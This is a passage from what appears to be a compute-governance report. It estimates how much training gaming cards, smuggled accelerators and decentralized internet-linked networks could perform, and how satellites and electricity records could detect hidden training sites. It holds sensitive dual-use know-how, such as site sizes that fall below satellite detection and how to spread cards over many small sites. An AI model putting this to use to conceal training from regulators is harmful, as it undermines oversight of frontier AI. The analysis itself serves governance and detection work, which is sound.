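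Even at that price, a gaming card is cheap next to a smuggled accelerator. In June, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported black-market prices of up to $1.1 million for Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, about twice the original cost. By November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, five to six times the American price. If that server holds the usual eight chips, each costs up to $425,000 and trains about as fast as five RTX 5090s, which would cost a tenth as much, $42,500. A buyer who chose the gaming cards could spend the difference on the engineering needed to link them.

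### The IAPS scenarios

The 2024 IAPS simulation follows Chinese buyers who try to collect as many gaming cards as possible by 2035, in three scenarios:

- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely succeeded and the rules for gaming cards stayed much the same.
- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because the US government would react, and treated it as an upper bound.
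- In the improved enforcement scenario, they have less access to legal imports and also have to smuggle.

In the simulations, the stockpile reached hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China would make itself. That would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use.

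Two and a half years later, the forecast looks right about the workshops and the demand. IAPS also predicted that buyers would have little reason to use gaming cards if they could smuggle accelerators or buy good Chinese chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Matching that in 16-bit training would take about 1.3 million RTX 5090s, a number as large as many of the stockpiles that IAPS expected would take a decade to build.

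Gaming cards have therefore been a supplement so far. The November prices for B300 servers suggest that smuggled accelerators have become harder to get, which would make gaming cards more attractive, but gaming cards are scarce too. Buyers now have the restricted access that IAPS imagined in its enforcement scenario, mainly because of a memory shortage rather than US government action.

No public evidence shows a single buyer gathering the hundreds of thousands of cards that the scenarios assume. The reports describe many workshops and resellers supplying many customers. A thousand companies with 300 cards each have as many in total as one company with 300,000, but none of the thousand could train a large model alone.

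### Running a model on an old mining rig

Stories about old hardware running impressive models have become common, but they are not evidence about training. *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, late November 2026) describes a hobbyist who ran a model with 120 billion parameters on a machine built for mining cryptocurrency, pooling 72 gigabytes of memory across mismatched graphics cards. The slowest link, a PCIe slot with one data lane instead of the usual 16, was only about 10% busy.

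A test by the same hobbyist shows why. HardverFokusz.hu's *Olcsó AI-szerverek építhetők bányász riserrel* (2026) reports that an 8-gigabyte card running a small model produced 56 tokens per second both in a full slot and through a single-lane mining adapter. The narrow link matters only while the model loads, which took 8 seconds, because the card then generates text using its own circuits and memory.

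Training the 120-billion-parameter model would take far more memory than running it. The rig's 72 gigabytes allow at most 4.8 bits per parameter, which is enough to run the model. Training at 16 bytes per parameter would take 1,920 gigabytes, 27 times what the rig has. The rig has enough memory to train a model of at most about 4.5 billion parameters.

A pipeline could pass its results through single-lane slots because it sends little data. But the methods that let gaming cards train models too large for the cards' own memory constantly load parameters from the computer's main memory. The kind of single lane common in mining rigs carries about 1 gigabyte per second, 1/32 of what an RTX 4090 gets from a full slot.

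Other recent examples also involve running models. Downing (2026), in *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second*, describes a $1,042 computer that runs a 35-billion-parameter model on three retired V100s. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit user pays $35 for a crypto mining rig* reports over 30 tokens per second from a model of the same size on graphics cards from around 2017. These cases matter for other reasons, because they show that someone who has stolen or downloaded a powerful model can run it on very cheap equipment, and that old cards still work and find buyers.

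Until Ethereum stopped rewarding miners in September 2022, operators filled halls with gaming cards to mine it. Each card worked alone, so the operators used cheap processors, little main memory, single-lane adapters and slow networks. Someone who wanted to train models at such a site could reuse the building, its power and cooling, and perhaps the cards, but would have to replace nearly everything else. Bitcoin sites are even less useful for training because their chips can only mine.

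### What a hall of 10,000 cards could train in a year

A hall as large as DeepSeek's could hold 10,000 RTX 4090s in 1,250 servers. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes at least 47 of these cards. Six servers, or 48 cards, would form one pipeline and hold one copy of the model, if the software keeps activations in main memory. The hall would have room for 208 copies, which would train on different text and average their gradients after every step.

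Using this many cards leaves them idle for more of the time than in a smaller cluster. In DeepSeek's 512-GPU test, each step covered 4,096 sequences of text, or 32 for each four-card pipeline, so the idle time was about 9%. With the same text per step, each of the 208 pipelines would get only 20 sequences and sit idle for 70% of the time. The owner can process more text per step, but beyond some point this makes learning less efficient. Idle time falls to 37% with four times as much text, or 34 million tokens, which is already about twice what Meta used per step for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

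Better scheduling could recover some of this time, and waiting for data would cost some. A fair allowance is that linked cards work at 60% of the speed of a single card. Lost time from failures takes off another tenth, as before. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, the hall performs

10,000 × 117 × 10¹² × 0.6 × 0.9 × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This assumes a fast network. A training step takes about 20 seconds, and each server must send about 47 gigabytes of gradients in that time. A 200-gigabit network card could send them in 2 seconds and 25-gigabit Ethernet in 15, if both ran at full speed. The 1-gigabit network of a typical office would take more than six minutes.

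The next table applies the same allowances to other cards. The RTX 3090's speed is for a 14-billion-parameter model and comes from *MegaTrain* (2026), a paper on training from main memory. The A100's speed comes from *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models that reports a test on 256 A100s, although it lists only 128 in the cluster. Because that speed already includes some losses from linking, the A100 figure is slightly too low.

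| 10,000 cards of this type | Speed per card before allowances (trillion FLOP/s) | Total in a year (FLOP) | Cards needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 30 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 196,000 |
| V100 | 39 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 151,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 117 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 |
| A100 | 144 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 41,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 193 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 30,000 |

The 60% allowance is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because none of the tests linked more than 96 gaming cards. If the owner could not process more text per step than DeepSeek did, the allowance would fall to about 30%, and the RTX 4090 hall would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If scheduling were as good as RoundPipe's on a single server, the allowance might rise to 80% and the year's total to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

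Even the low figure matches the computation used to train earlier frontier models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10²⁵ FLOP. With current methods, the same computation would produce a considerably better model. On the central estimate, a training run in the hall would also exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within three weeks.

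The cards for a hall of RTX 5090s would cost $50 million to $85 million at this autumn's American prices. Old accelerators cost less for the same amount of work. A used V100 with 32 gigabytes sells for about $700, according to TWiT.tv's *Affordable AI* (2026), so 10,000 of them would cost $7 million and do a fifth of the work of the RTX 5090s. Their owner would pay more for electricity, and would have to find 10,000 in working order.

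A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper bound for most of the Claude models released in 2026, would take the RTX 4090 hall five years and the RTX 5090 hall three. To finish in one year, the owner would need 30,000 RTX 5090s and would have to keep them all busy on a single model, with each card processing even less text per step.

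## Linking cards over the internet

Cards can also stay with their owners and train together over the internet, without a hall. The main obstacle is slow connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, roughly 1/400 of each card's share of a 200-gigabit network card in a server. Messages also take tens of milliseconds to cross a country, and home computers drop out without warning.

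### Why ordinary training would take 5,000 years

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Suppose that many home computers train it with plain data parallelism. With 63 million tokens per step, the run takes 235,000 steps. At each step, every computer has to send and receive 671 billion gradients of 32 bits each:

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

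Over 235,000 steps, the exchanges would take more than 5,000 years, however fast the chips are. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the computers could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

### Training alone and averaging now and then

Low-communication training makes these exchanges rarer and smaller. The best-known method, DiLoCo, dates from 2023 and works in rounds:

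1. Every node starts with the same model and trains its copy alone, on its own text, for a set number of steps.
2. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference captures everything the node learned in that round.
3. The nodes exchange these differences and average them.
4. Each node uses the average to update the starting model, so that all copies are identical again.

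The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies of the model diverge while they train separately. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of performance with up to 500 local steps per round, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold.

The nodes can also compress what they send by rounding the numbers to fewer bits or leaving most of them out. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that did both with a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less.

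Some parameters change slowly but steadily and might never be among the largest 64. Error feedback solves this problem. Each node stores whatever it left out and adds it to the next round's changes:

amount to consider = 0.95 × stored remainder + this round's change

new remainder = amount to consider − amount sent

For example, suppose that a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round and the node sends only amounts above 1. Each round, the node multiplies the unsent amount by 0.95, which makes old remainders fade gradually, and adds the new change. The total grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the node sends it in the fourth round.

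Nodes can keep training during an exchange. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, does this by sending one part of the model at a time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a similar system from the startup Pluralis Research. Its nodes average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so they average each parameter once every 400 steps. A node has trained further by the time an average arrives, so it adds only the difference between the average and the values it had sent. This preserves the training it did while waiting.

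To hide the whole exchange behind computation, a node needs a connection of at least this speed:

bits per second = 2 × parameters × bits per number × share of numbers sent ÷ (local steps × seconds per step)

The table shows the results of this formula for the DeepSeek V3 example, assuming a target of 100 days for the run, which allows 37 seconds per step.

| Method | Connection needed (megabits per second) | Total transfer time at 60 megabits per second |
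|---|---|---|
| Exchange all numbers after every step, at 32 bits | 1,170,000 | 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 2,300 | 11 years |
| Also round the numbers to 4 bits | 290 | 16 months |
| Also send only a quarter of the numbers | 73 | 4 months |

In the last row, all nodes send the same randomly chosen quarter, so they don't need to send positions. Together, the three changes reduce the traffic by a factor of 16,000, which makes a home connection almost fast enough.

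Epoch AI stresses that many of these methods are untested at large scale or in combination, but it is optimistic because developers have used few of them so far. INTELLECT-1 used only 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that if developers sent only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, the same connections could support a model eight times as large, which would justify about 64 times as much training computation.

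However, every node in this example must hold the whole model. Training DeepSeek V3 at 16 bytes per parameter takes 10.7 terabytes of memory, as much as about 450 RTX 4090s have. For large models, DiLoCo can therefore link clusters but not single gaming cards.

### Splitting the model between small cards

Owners of single cards can instead split the model into a pipeline that runs from one home to the next. In SWARM, a method from 2023, several nodes hold the same layers, so the work can go to another node when one drops out. Long (2024) argues for this approach on behalf of Pluralis in *Decentralized Training Looms*, noting that a single layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training that layer takes about 14 gigabytes, so an RTX 4090 could do it but an 8-gigabyte card could not.

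Larger models make pipelines easier to run over slow links. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that passes between nodes but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so the nodes have more time to send each piece of data.

Even so, an ordinary pipeline sends far too much data for the internet. In Pluralis-8B, the model trained by Avraham and colleagues, each node would normally pass on 5,120 numbers per token. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, that is 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical card processes the sequence in 0.28 seconds.

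Pluralis's solution, Protocol Models, restricts what each layer adds to a combination of about 51 fixed patterns. A node then sends 51 numbers per token, and the next node can reconstruct the full output exactly. This cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds, plus the delay of the connection. In the actual run, nodes in the middle of the pipeline waited a median of 0.14 seconds for data, about half as long as they spent computing. The restriction makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the 12 billion an unrestricted model of the same shape would have.

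Reinforcement learning suits small cards better. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a few training nodes adjust the parameters. Writing the answers takes most of the computing time, and each node can do it alone with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the startup Prime Intellect, the nodes that wrote answers used four times as much computing power as the training nodes. The model in that run has 32 billion parameters, so three RTX 4090s have enough memory to run it in 16 bits, while training it would take at least 22 of the cards.

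### What each additional copy costs

Averaging more copies makes training less efficient, even with perfect connections. From the results of Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, then n nodes need this many times the computation of a single node:

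1.5^(log₈ n)

The result is 2.3 for 64 nodes and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. The measurements stop at eight nodes, so the true figure for 10,000 could be much higher or lower.

The penalty depends on the number of model copies, not the number of cards. The hall of 10,000 RTX 4090s would have only 208 copies, so the formula gives 2.8 instead of 6. This favors an owner who can put a few dozen cards in each place over many people with one card each.

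The number of copies already seems to limit real runs. The last stage of the Pluralis-8B pipeline held up all the others, but Pluralis kept it at 16 nodes because more copies would have drifted further apart. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that adding full copies beyond a couple of dozen brings diminishing returns. His company, Macrocosmos, sells a rival approach that splits the model, so he has an interest in the argument, but Pluralis's decision supports it.

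### Who has trained what, and on which chips

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, members of a community contribute the computing power and no central organization coordinates the work. According to the paper, no project has yet become fully decentralized. Pluralis-8B, for example, was open to the public, but a server run by Pluralis controlled which nodes could join.

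The table lists runs of both kinds. The totals for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are 6 FLOP times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Run | Parameters (billion) | Total FLOP | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes | Up to 112 H100s |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32, reinforcement learning only | – | More than 800 nodes | Contributed GPUs, types not listed |
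| Node0, by Pluralis (2025) | 7.5 | – | More than 1,700 GPUs | Consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 nodes on average | At least 8 B200s per node |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, by Google (2026) | 12 | – | One company, four US regions | Google's datacenter chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 nodes, about 60 at a time | 55% gaming cards, plus Pluralis's own machines |
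| Orion-100B (2026) | 100, stopped early | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 nodes in five data centers | One A100 per node |

Only the two Pluralis runs clearly relied on gaming cards. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a smaller run that preceded them, which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days. The same run would have taken eight V100s more than three months, so the volunteers' hardware did the work of about 33 V100s.

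Pluralis-8B is the most informative test because Avraham and colleagues published so much about it. The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens. Contributors needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, in a computer with at least 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The median node had 504 gigabytes of main memory and downloaded at 703 megabits per second. Hardly any gaming computer has that much main memory, so many of the "consumer" cards were probably in servers.

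Although 55% of contributors used gaming cards, those cards also did a smaller share of the work. The other contributors had faster cards, either workstation cards or the L40S, a datacenter card. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and placed four more in each of the five middle stages, for a total of 44. Its machines in the first and last stages were each rated at 504 trillion FLOP/s, which matches Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. If all 44 were alike, Pluralis supplied 56% of the run's computing power, and gaming cards, at their ratings for 32-bit totals, supplied only about an eighth.

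The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated speed as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run recovered even when many left at once. But its average speed was only 8.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what 22 H100s deliver in a data center. The model learned almost as well as a reference model trained on a single cluster, but the reference used the same compression, so the effect of compression on the model's quality remains uncertain.

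Covenant-72B is the largest run in the table and produced the best model of those that can be compared directly. It scored 67% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judges that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Earlier decentralized models scored much lower, with INTELLECT-1 at 33% and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience at 24%, no better than guessing among four answers.

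Lidin and colleagues report that nodes computed for 20 minutes in each round and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. That is hard to reconcile with the connection limits they describe, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Even with 146-fold compression, each node's update is about 16 gigabits, which takes more than two minutes to upload. Each node also downloads up to 19 such updates, which takes another ten minutes. At these speeds, if computing and transfers didn't overlap, nodes would compute less than 70% of the time, not the reported 94.5%. Either the connections were faster or the nodes transferred much of the data while computing.

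Google's test counts as distributed training as Kryś and colleagues define it. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained its model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. In simulations with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also mixed two generations of its chips in one run without loss of quality, which suggests that an owner could combine new accelerators with old ones.

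Orion-100B comes closest to a test of old accelerators. Each of its 48 A100s held a sixteenth of the model, and they trained at about 65% of the speed of A100s in one building. Pauses to synchronize the copies of the model brought the speed closer to half. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, the network would need seven years to process the 2 trillion tokens normally used to train a model of this size. The run shows that single A100s in different cities can hold and train a very large model together, but 48 are far too few to finish training one.

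Moving from servers to ordinary homes and offices would add problems. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls, incompatible software and unreliable long-distance networks among the obstacles to pooling GPUs from many institutions. Macrocosmos already runs a small network for home computers, but Cruz says it needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed and quality.

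### How many people would join

Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. According to Epoch AI, it peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in 100 days, about as much as the hall of 10,000 RTX 4090s performs in a year. Long gives a lower peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would halve the total.

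Kryś and colleagues warn against translating Folding@home's speed directly into AI training, because the two kinds of work are so different. The number of participants is a better guide. Folding@home, the most successful volunteer computing project ever, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, which came during the pandemic, when many people wanted to help with medical research. Recruiting 1% of the roughly 150 million gaming cards in use today would mean attracting more than five times as many GPUs.

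If 280,000 average gaming cards joined today and reached the 24% utilization of Pluralis-8B, they would deliver 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, almost exactly Folding@home's record. But only about 2% of gaming cards have the 24 gigabytes of memory that Pluralis required. If their owners joined at the same rate, the network would have 5,600 cards and perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a tenth of what the 280,000 average cards would perform. Training with so many copies of the model would reduce the benefit further.

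Payment could attract more people than goodwill. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a proposal to train AI on idle gaming computers and possibly reward their owners. A patent doesn't mean Microsoft will build such a service. Interest also still seems limited, since only 612 different clients tried to join Pluralis's run, and 208 got in.

Bitcoin is the most optimistic comparison for a training network. Long estimates that Bitcoin miners used 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, and Epoch AI values their equipment and sites at about $30 billion. That would be enough to build a gigawatt-scale AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Since mining chips can't train models, the comparison shows only how much investment a network can attract if it pays reliably. Bitcoin pays miners automatically in a currency they can sell at once, while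 a training network would have to earn its money from a model that might turn out worse than free alternatives.

### Whether such networks will catch up

Epoch AI finds that decentralized training runs started small but became 600,000 times larger between 2020 and 2025. They grew about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough hardware to continue at that pace, and concludes that they won't reach the frontier this decade.

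How much the networks can grow depends on how large they are now. Epoch AI puts the largest one, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That appears to be ten times too high, since 20 nodes with eight B200s each have a combined 16-bit rating of less than 4 × 10¹⁷. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives about 8 million tokens per step for the run. At 30 steps every 21 minutes, that works out to 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The lower speed also fits Epoch AI's conclusion that networks could grow 30-fold before they match Folding@home, and 3,000-fold before they match the investment in Bitcoin. At 20-fold growth a year, they would match Folding@home in little more than a year.

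The runs of 2026 support Epoch AI's caution. Epoch AI's largest examples at the end of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another twentyfold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast, used a twentieth of that, and the other runs in the table with known totals used far less. Developers spent the year getting training to work under harder conditions, such as smaller cards and open participation, and may return to larger runs. But OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra probably used more than a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

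Decentralized developers may matter even without catching up with the frontier. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, a network that matched Folding@home could perform at least a fifth of the computation for any one of them in 100 days. Better algorithms would also help decentralized developers, and Epoch AI expects their models to trail the frontier by less than the gap in hardware suggests. Avraham and colleagues add that communication becomes less of a problem as models grow, though they also find that longer pipelines need more coordination.

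*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs if distributed training continues to scale. On present evidence, that seems unlikely for decentralized networks, because they recruit in public, and Pluralis displayed the locations of its nodes on a website. The warning is more convincing for a single owner with many modest sites, who doesn't need to recruit anyone or trust strangers.

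Such an owner could spread the hall's 10,000 RTX 4090s over 208 sites, each with 48 cards and a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per number, each site would exchange 560 gigabits per round, which takes 2.6 hours over a 60-megabit-per-second connection. If every step takes 20 seconds, as in the hall, 500 local steps take 2.8 hours, so the exchange could just finish while the cards keep training. The sites would still perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, but with the penalty for 208 copies, the resulting model would be about as good as one the hall could train with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

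## Working out what power use and heat would reveal

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and cooling equipment uses more electricity to remove it. Including cooling, each of the 208 sites with 48 RTX 4090s would draw about 50 kilowatts (kW), as much as 40 average American homes. A hall with all 10,000 cards would draw about 10 megawatts (MW), while a single card at home adds about half a household's usual consumption. An inspector would have very different chances of finding the hardware in these three cases.

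### Older chips and gaming cards use more power for the same work

A chip's rated power is roughly the most electricity it draws under a sustained load. Together with the rated speed, it gives the power needed for one H100-equivalent:

power per H100-equivalent = rated power × 989 ÷ rated speed in trillion FLOP/s

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Announces Hopper Architecture and H100 GPU* gives 400 watts for the A100, so its result is 400 × 989 ÷ 312, or about 1,270 watts. The V100 is rated at 300 watts. The specification sheet *RTX 4090* gives 450 watts for that card, and HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives 575 watts for the RTX 5090. Each gaming card has two results because it has two rated 16-bit speeds.

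| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Rated 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip power per H100-equivalent (kW) | With servers and cooling (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 989 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| A100 | 400 | 312 | 1.27 | 2.9 |
| V100 | 300 | 125 | 2.37 | 5.4 |
| RTX 4090 | 450 | 330 or 165 | 1.35 or 2.69 | 3.1 or 6.2 |
| RTX 5090 | 575 | 419 or 210 | 1.36 or 2.71 | 3.1 or 6.2 |

The last column extends an estimate for the H100 from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, because it also powers processors, memory and fans. Training jobs draw about 80% of that, or 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds another 30% to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%. Each H100 therefore accounts for 1.6 kW at the electricity meter, 2.3 times its own rating.

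Applying the same factor to every chip is a simplification. DeepSeek's servers with eight ordinary A100 cards drew only 2,500 watts each, or about 1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, which is no more than the H100 draws. Those cards ran about a sixth slower than the 400-watt version. Servers with gaming cards may also need less power than the table shows, because they have less networking equipment.

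The next table shows what each type of chip could do in a hall that draws 10 MW in total. It uses the speeds and allowances from the earlier example of a 10,000-card hall. The H100's speed comes from Meta's large cluster and already includes the losses from linking chips.

| Chip | Number in a 10 MW hall | Training in a year (FLOP) | Power to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year (MW) | Power to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year (MW) |
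|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6,300 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 14 |
| A100 | 10,900 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 | 37 |
| RTX 5090 | 7,600 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | 9,700 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 | 52 |
| V100 | 14,600 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 103 |

A hall of RTX 4090s needs 3.6 times as much power as a hall of H100s for the same training, and a hall of V100s needs seven times as much. The A100s would do better with Nvidia's fast links. At the speed Meta reached with A100s linked this way, the hall would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

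New accelerators use less power per H100-equivalent than any of these. Parshall estimates that an air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200s does the work of about 18 H100s and draws 18 kW with cooling, or 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Power use is therefore a better clue to old chips and gaming cards than to new accelerators with no known owner.

### What satellites can pick out

Koopmanschap and Barten work out how a data center's appearance changes with its size, and find that cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

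At 1 MW, a data center can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container and needs only the kind of air conditioner found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 MW but are weak at detecting 1 MW sites, and that a 0.1 MW site has no distinctive exterior. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures of the same exteriors, but they need access to the airspace. These conclusions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

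The 10 MW figure comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that identifies satellite images of data centers. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss all four one time in 16.

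The sample also contains no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't establish where in that range detection starts to work. Halls of RTX 4090s, RTX 5090s or A100s that perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would all fall in this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Parshall also writes that satellites readily detect sites above 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten, so this is not independent confirmation.

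Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. With Parshall's allowance for cooling, 10 MW supports closer to 6,000. A 10 MW hall of RTX 4090s does only as much training as 1,700 H100s, so satellites could find gaming cards at a much lower level of computing power than H100s.

Public searches so far have concentrated on much larger sites. Epoch AI relies mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements to study data centers it has heard about, according to its *Methodology*. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, it had located sites with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it won't find some obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant AI computing power.

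Thermal cameras can show whether a site is running, but the amount of heat doesn't show whether the site is mining bitcoin or running AI. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a satellite image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, which *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* also describes. The image distinguishes features 3.5 meters across and shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. An AI data center using the same amount of electricity would give off the same amount of heat.

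### What electricity records add

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, starts with a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. At 1.6 kW each, they draw 26 kW around the clock. The average American home uses 1.2 kW, so the cluster would stand out on a residential meter. It would also probably need a second air conditioner that ran all year. That leaves about 20 million commercial meters and a million industrial ones to check.

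Parshall uses a 2018 government survey of commercial buildings to narrow these down. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, with a standard error of 39,000. Koopmanschap and Barten had suggested that a steady load of 100 kW would go unnoticed among millions of similar customers, but the survey indicates that far fewer buildings use that much, since fewer than a million average even 25 kW.

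A training cluster also differs from most businesses in running at night. This raises its load factor, which is a site's average electricity use divided by its peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains day and night stays close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six, or 0.8%, with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the US building stock, the equivalent of only 7.5 buildings out of 492,000 had load factors above 0.9.

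If 0.8% of the 943,000 buildings have such a steady load, an inspectorate would have about 7,000 to check. The sample had only six cases, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 2,600 to 15,000. Even 15,000 is manageable, since OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out around 30,000 inspections a year.

The sample's makeup is a bigger problem than its size. Most of the 796 buildings belong to universities or public bodies, so the sample probably includes too few of the businesses that run all night. The computer model assumes standard opening hours and so produces almost no steady loads, which is the opposite of what an inspector would want. The 2018 survey came before most of the recent data center construction and has no category for data centers.

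Gaming cards would be easier to find than Parshall's H100s. The MIRI draft allows about 48 to 54 RTX 4090s in one place, and they would draw 50 to 55 kW with cooling. The 16 older A100s that reach the draft's memory limit would draw only about 15 kW. To find the A100s, an inspectorate would have to set its power threshold well below 25 kW and check more buildings.

Much of the necessary data already exists. About 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters, which can record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes, often enough to calculate an average and a load factor. Someone still has to request the records, and the method assumes that they have not been falsified. Parshall limits the conclusions to a government that searches its own country and trusts its meters, and leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. Foreign inspectors would depend on the host country's utilities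 for records, and satellites are the only one of the two methods they could use without permission.

### Mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges

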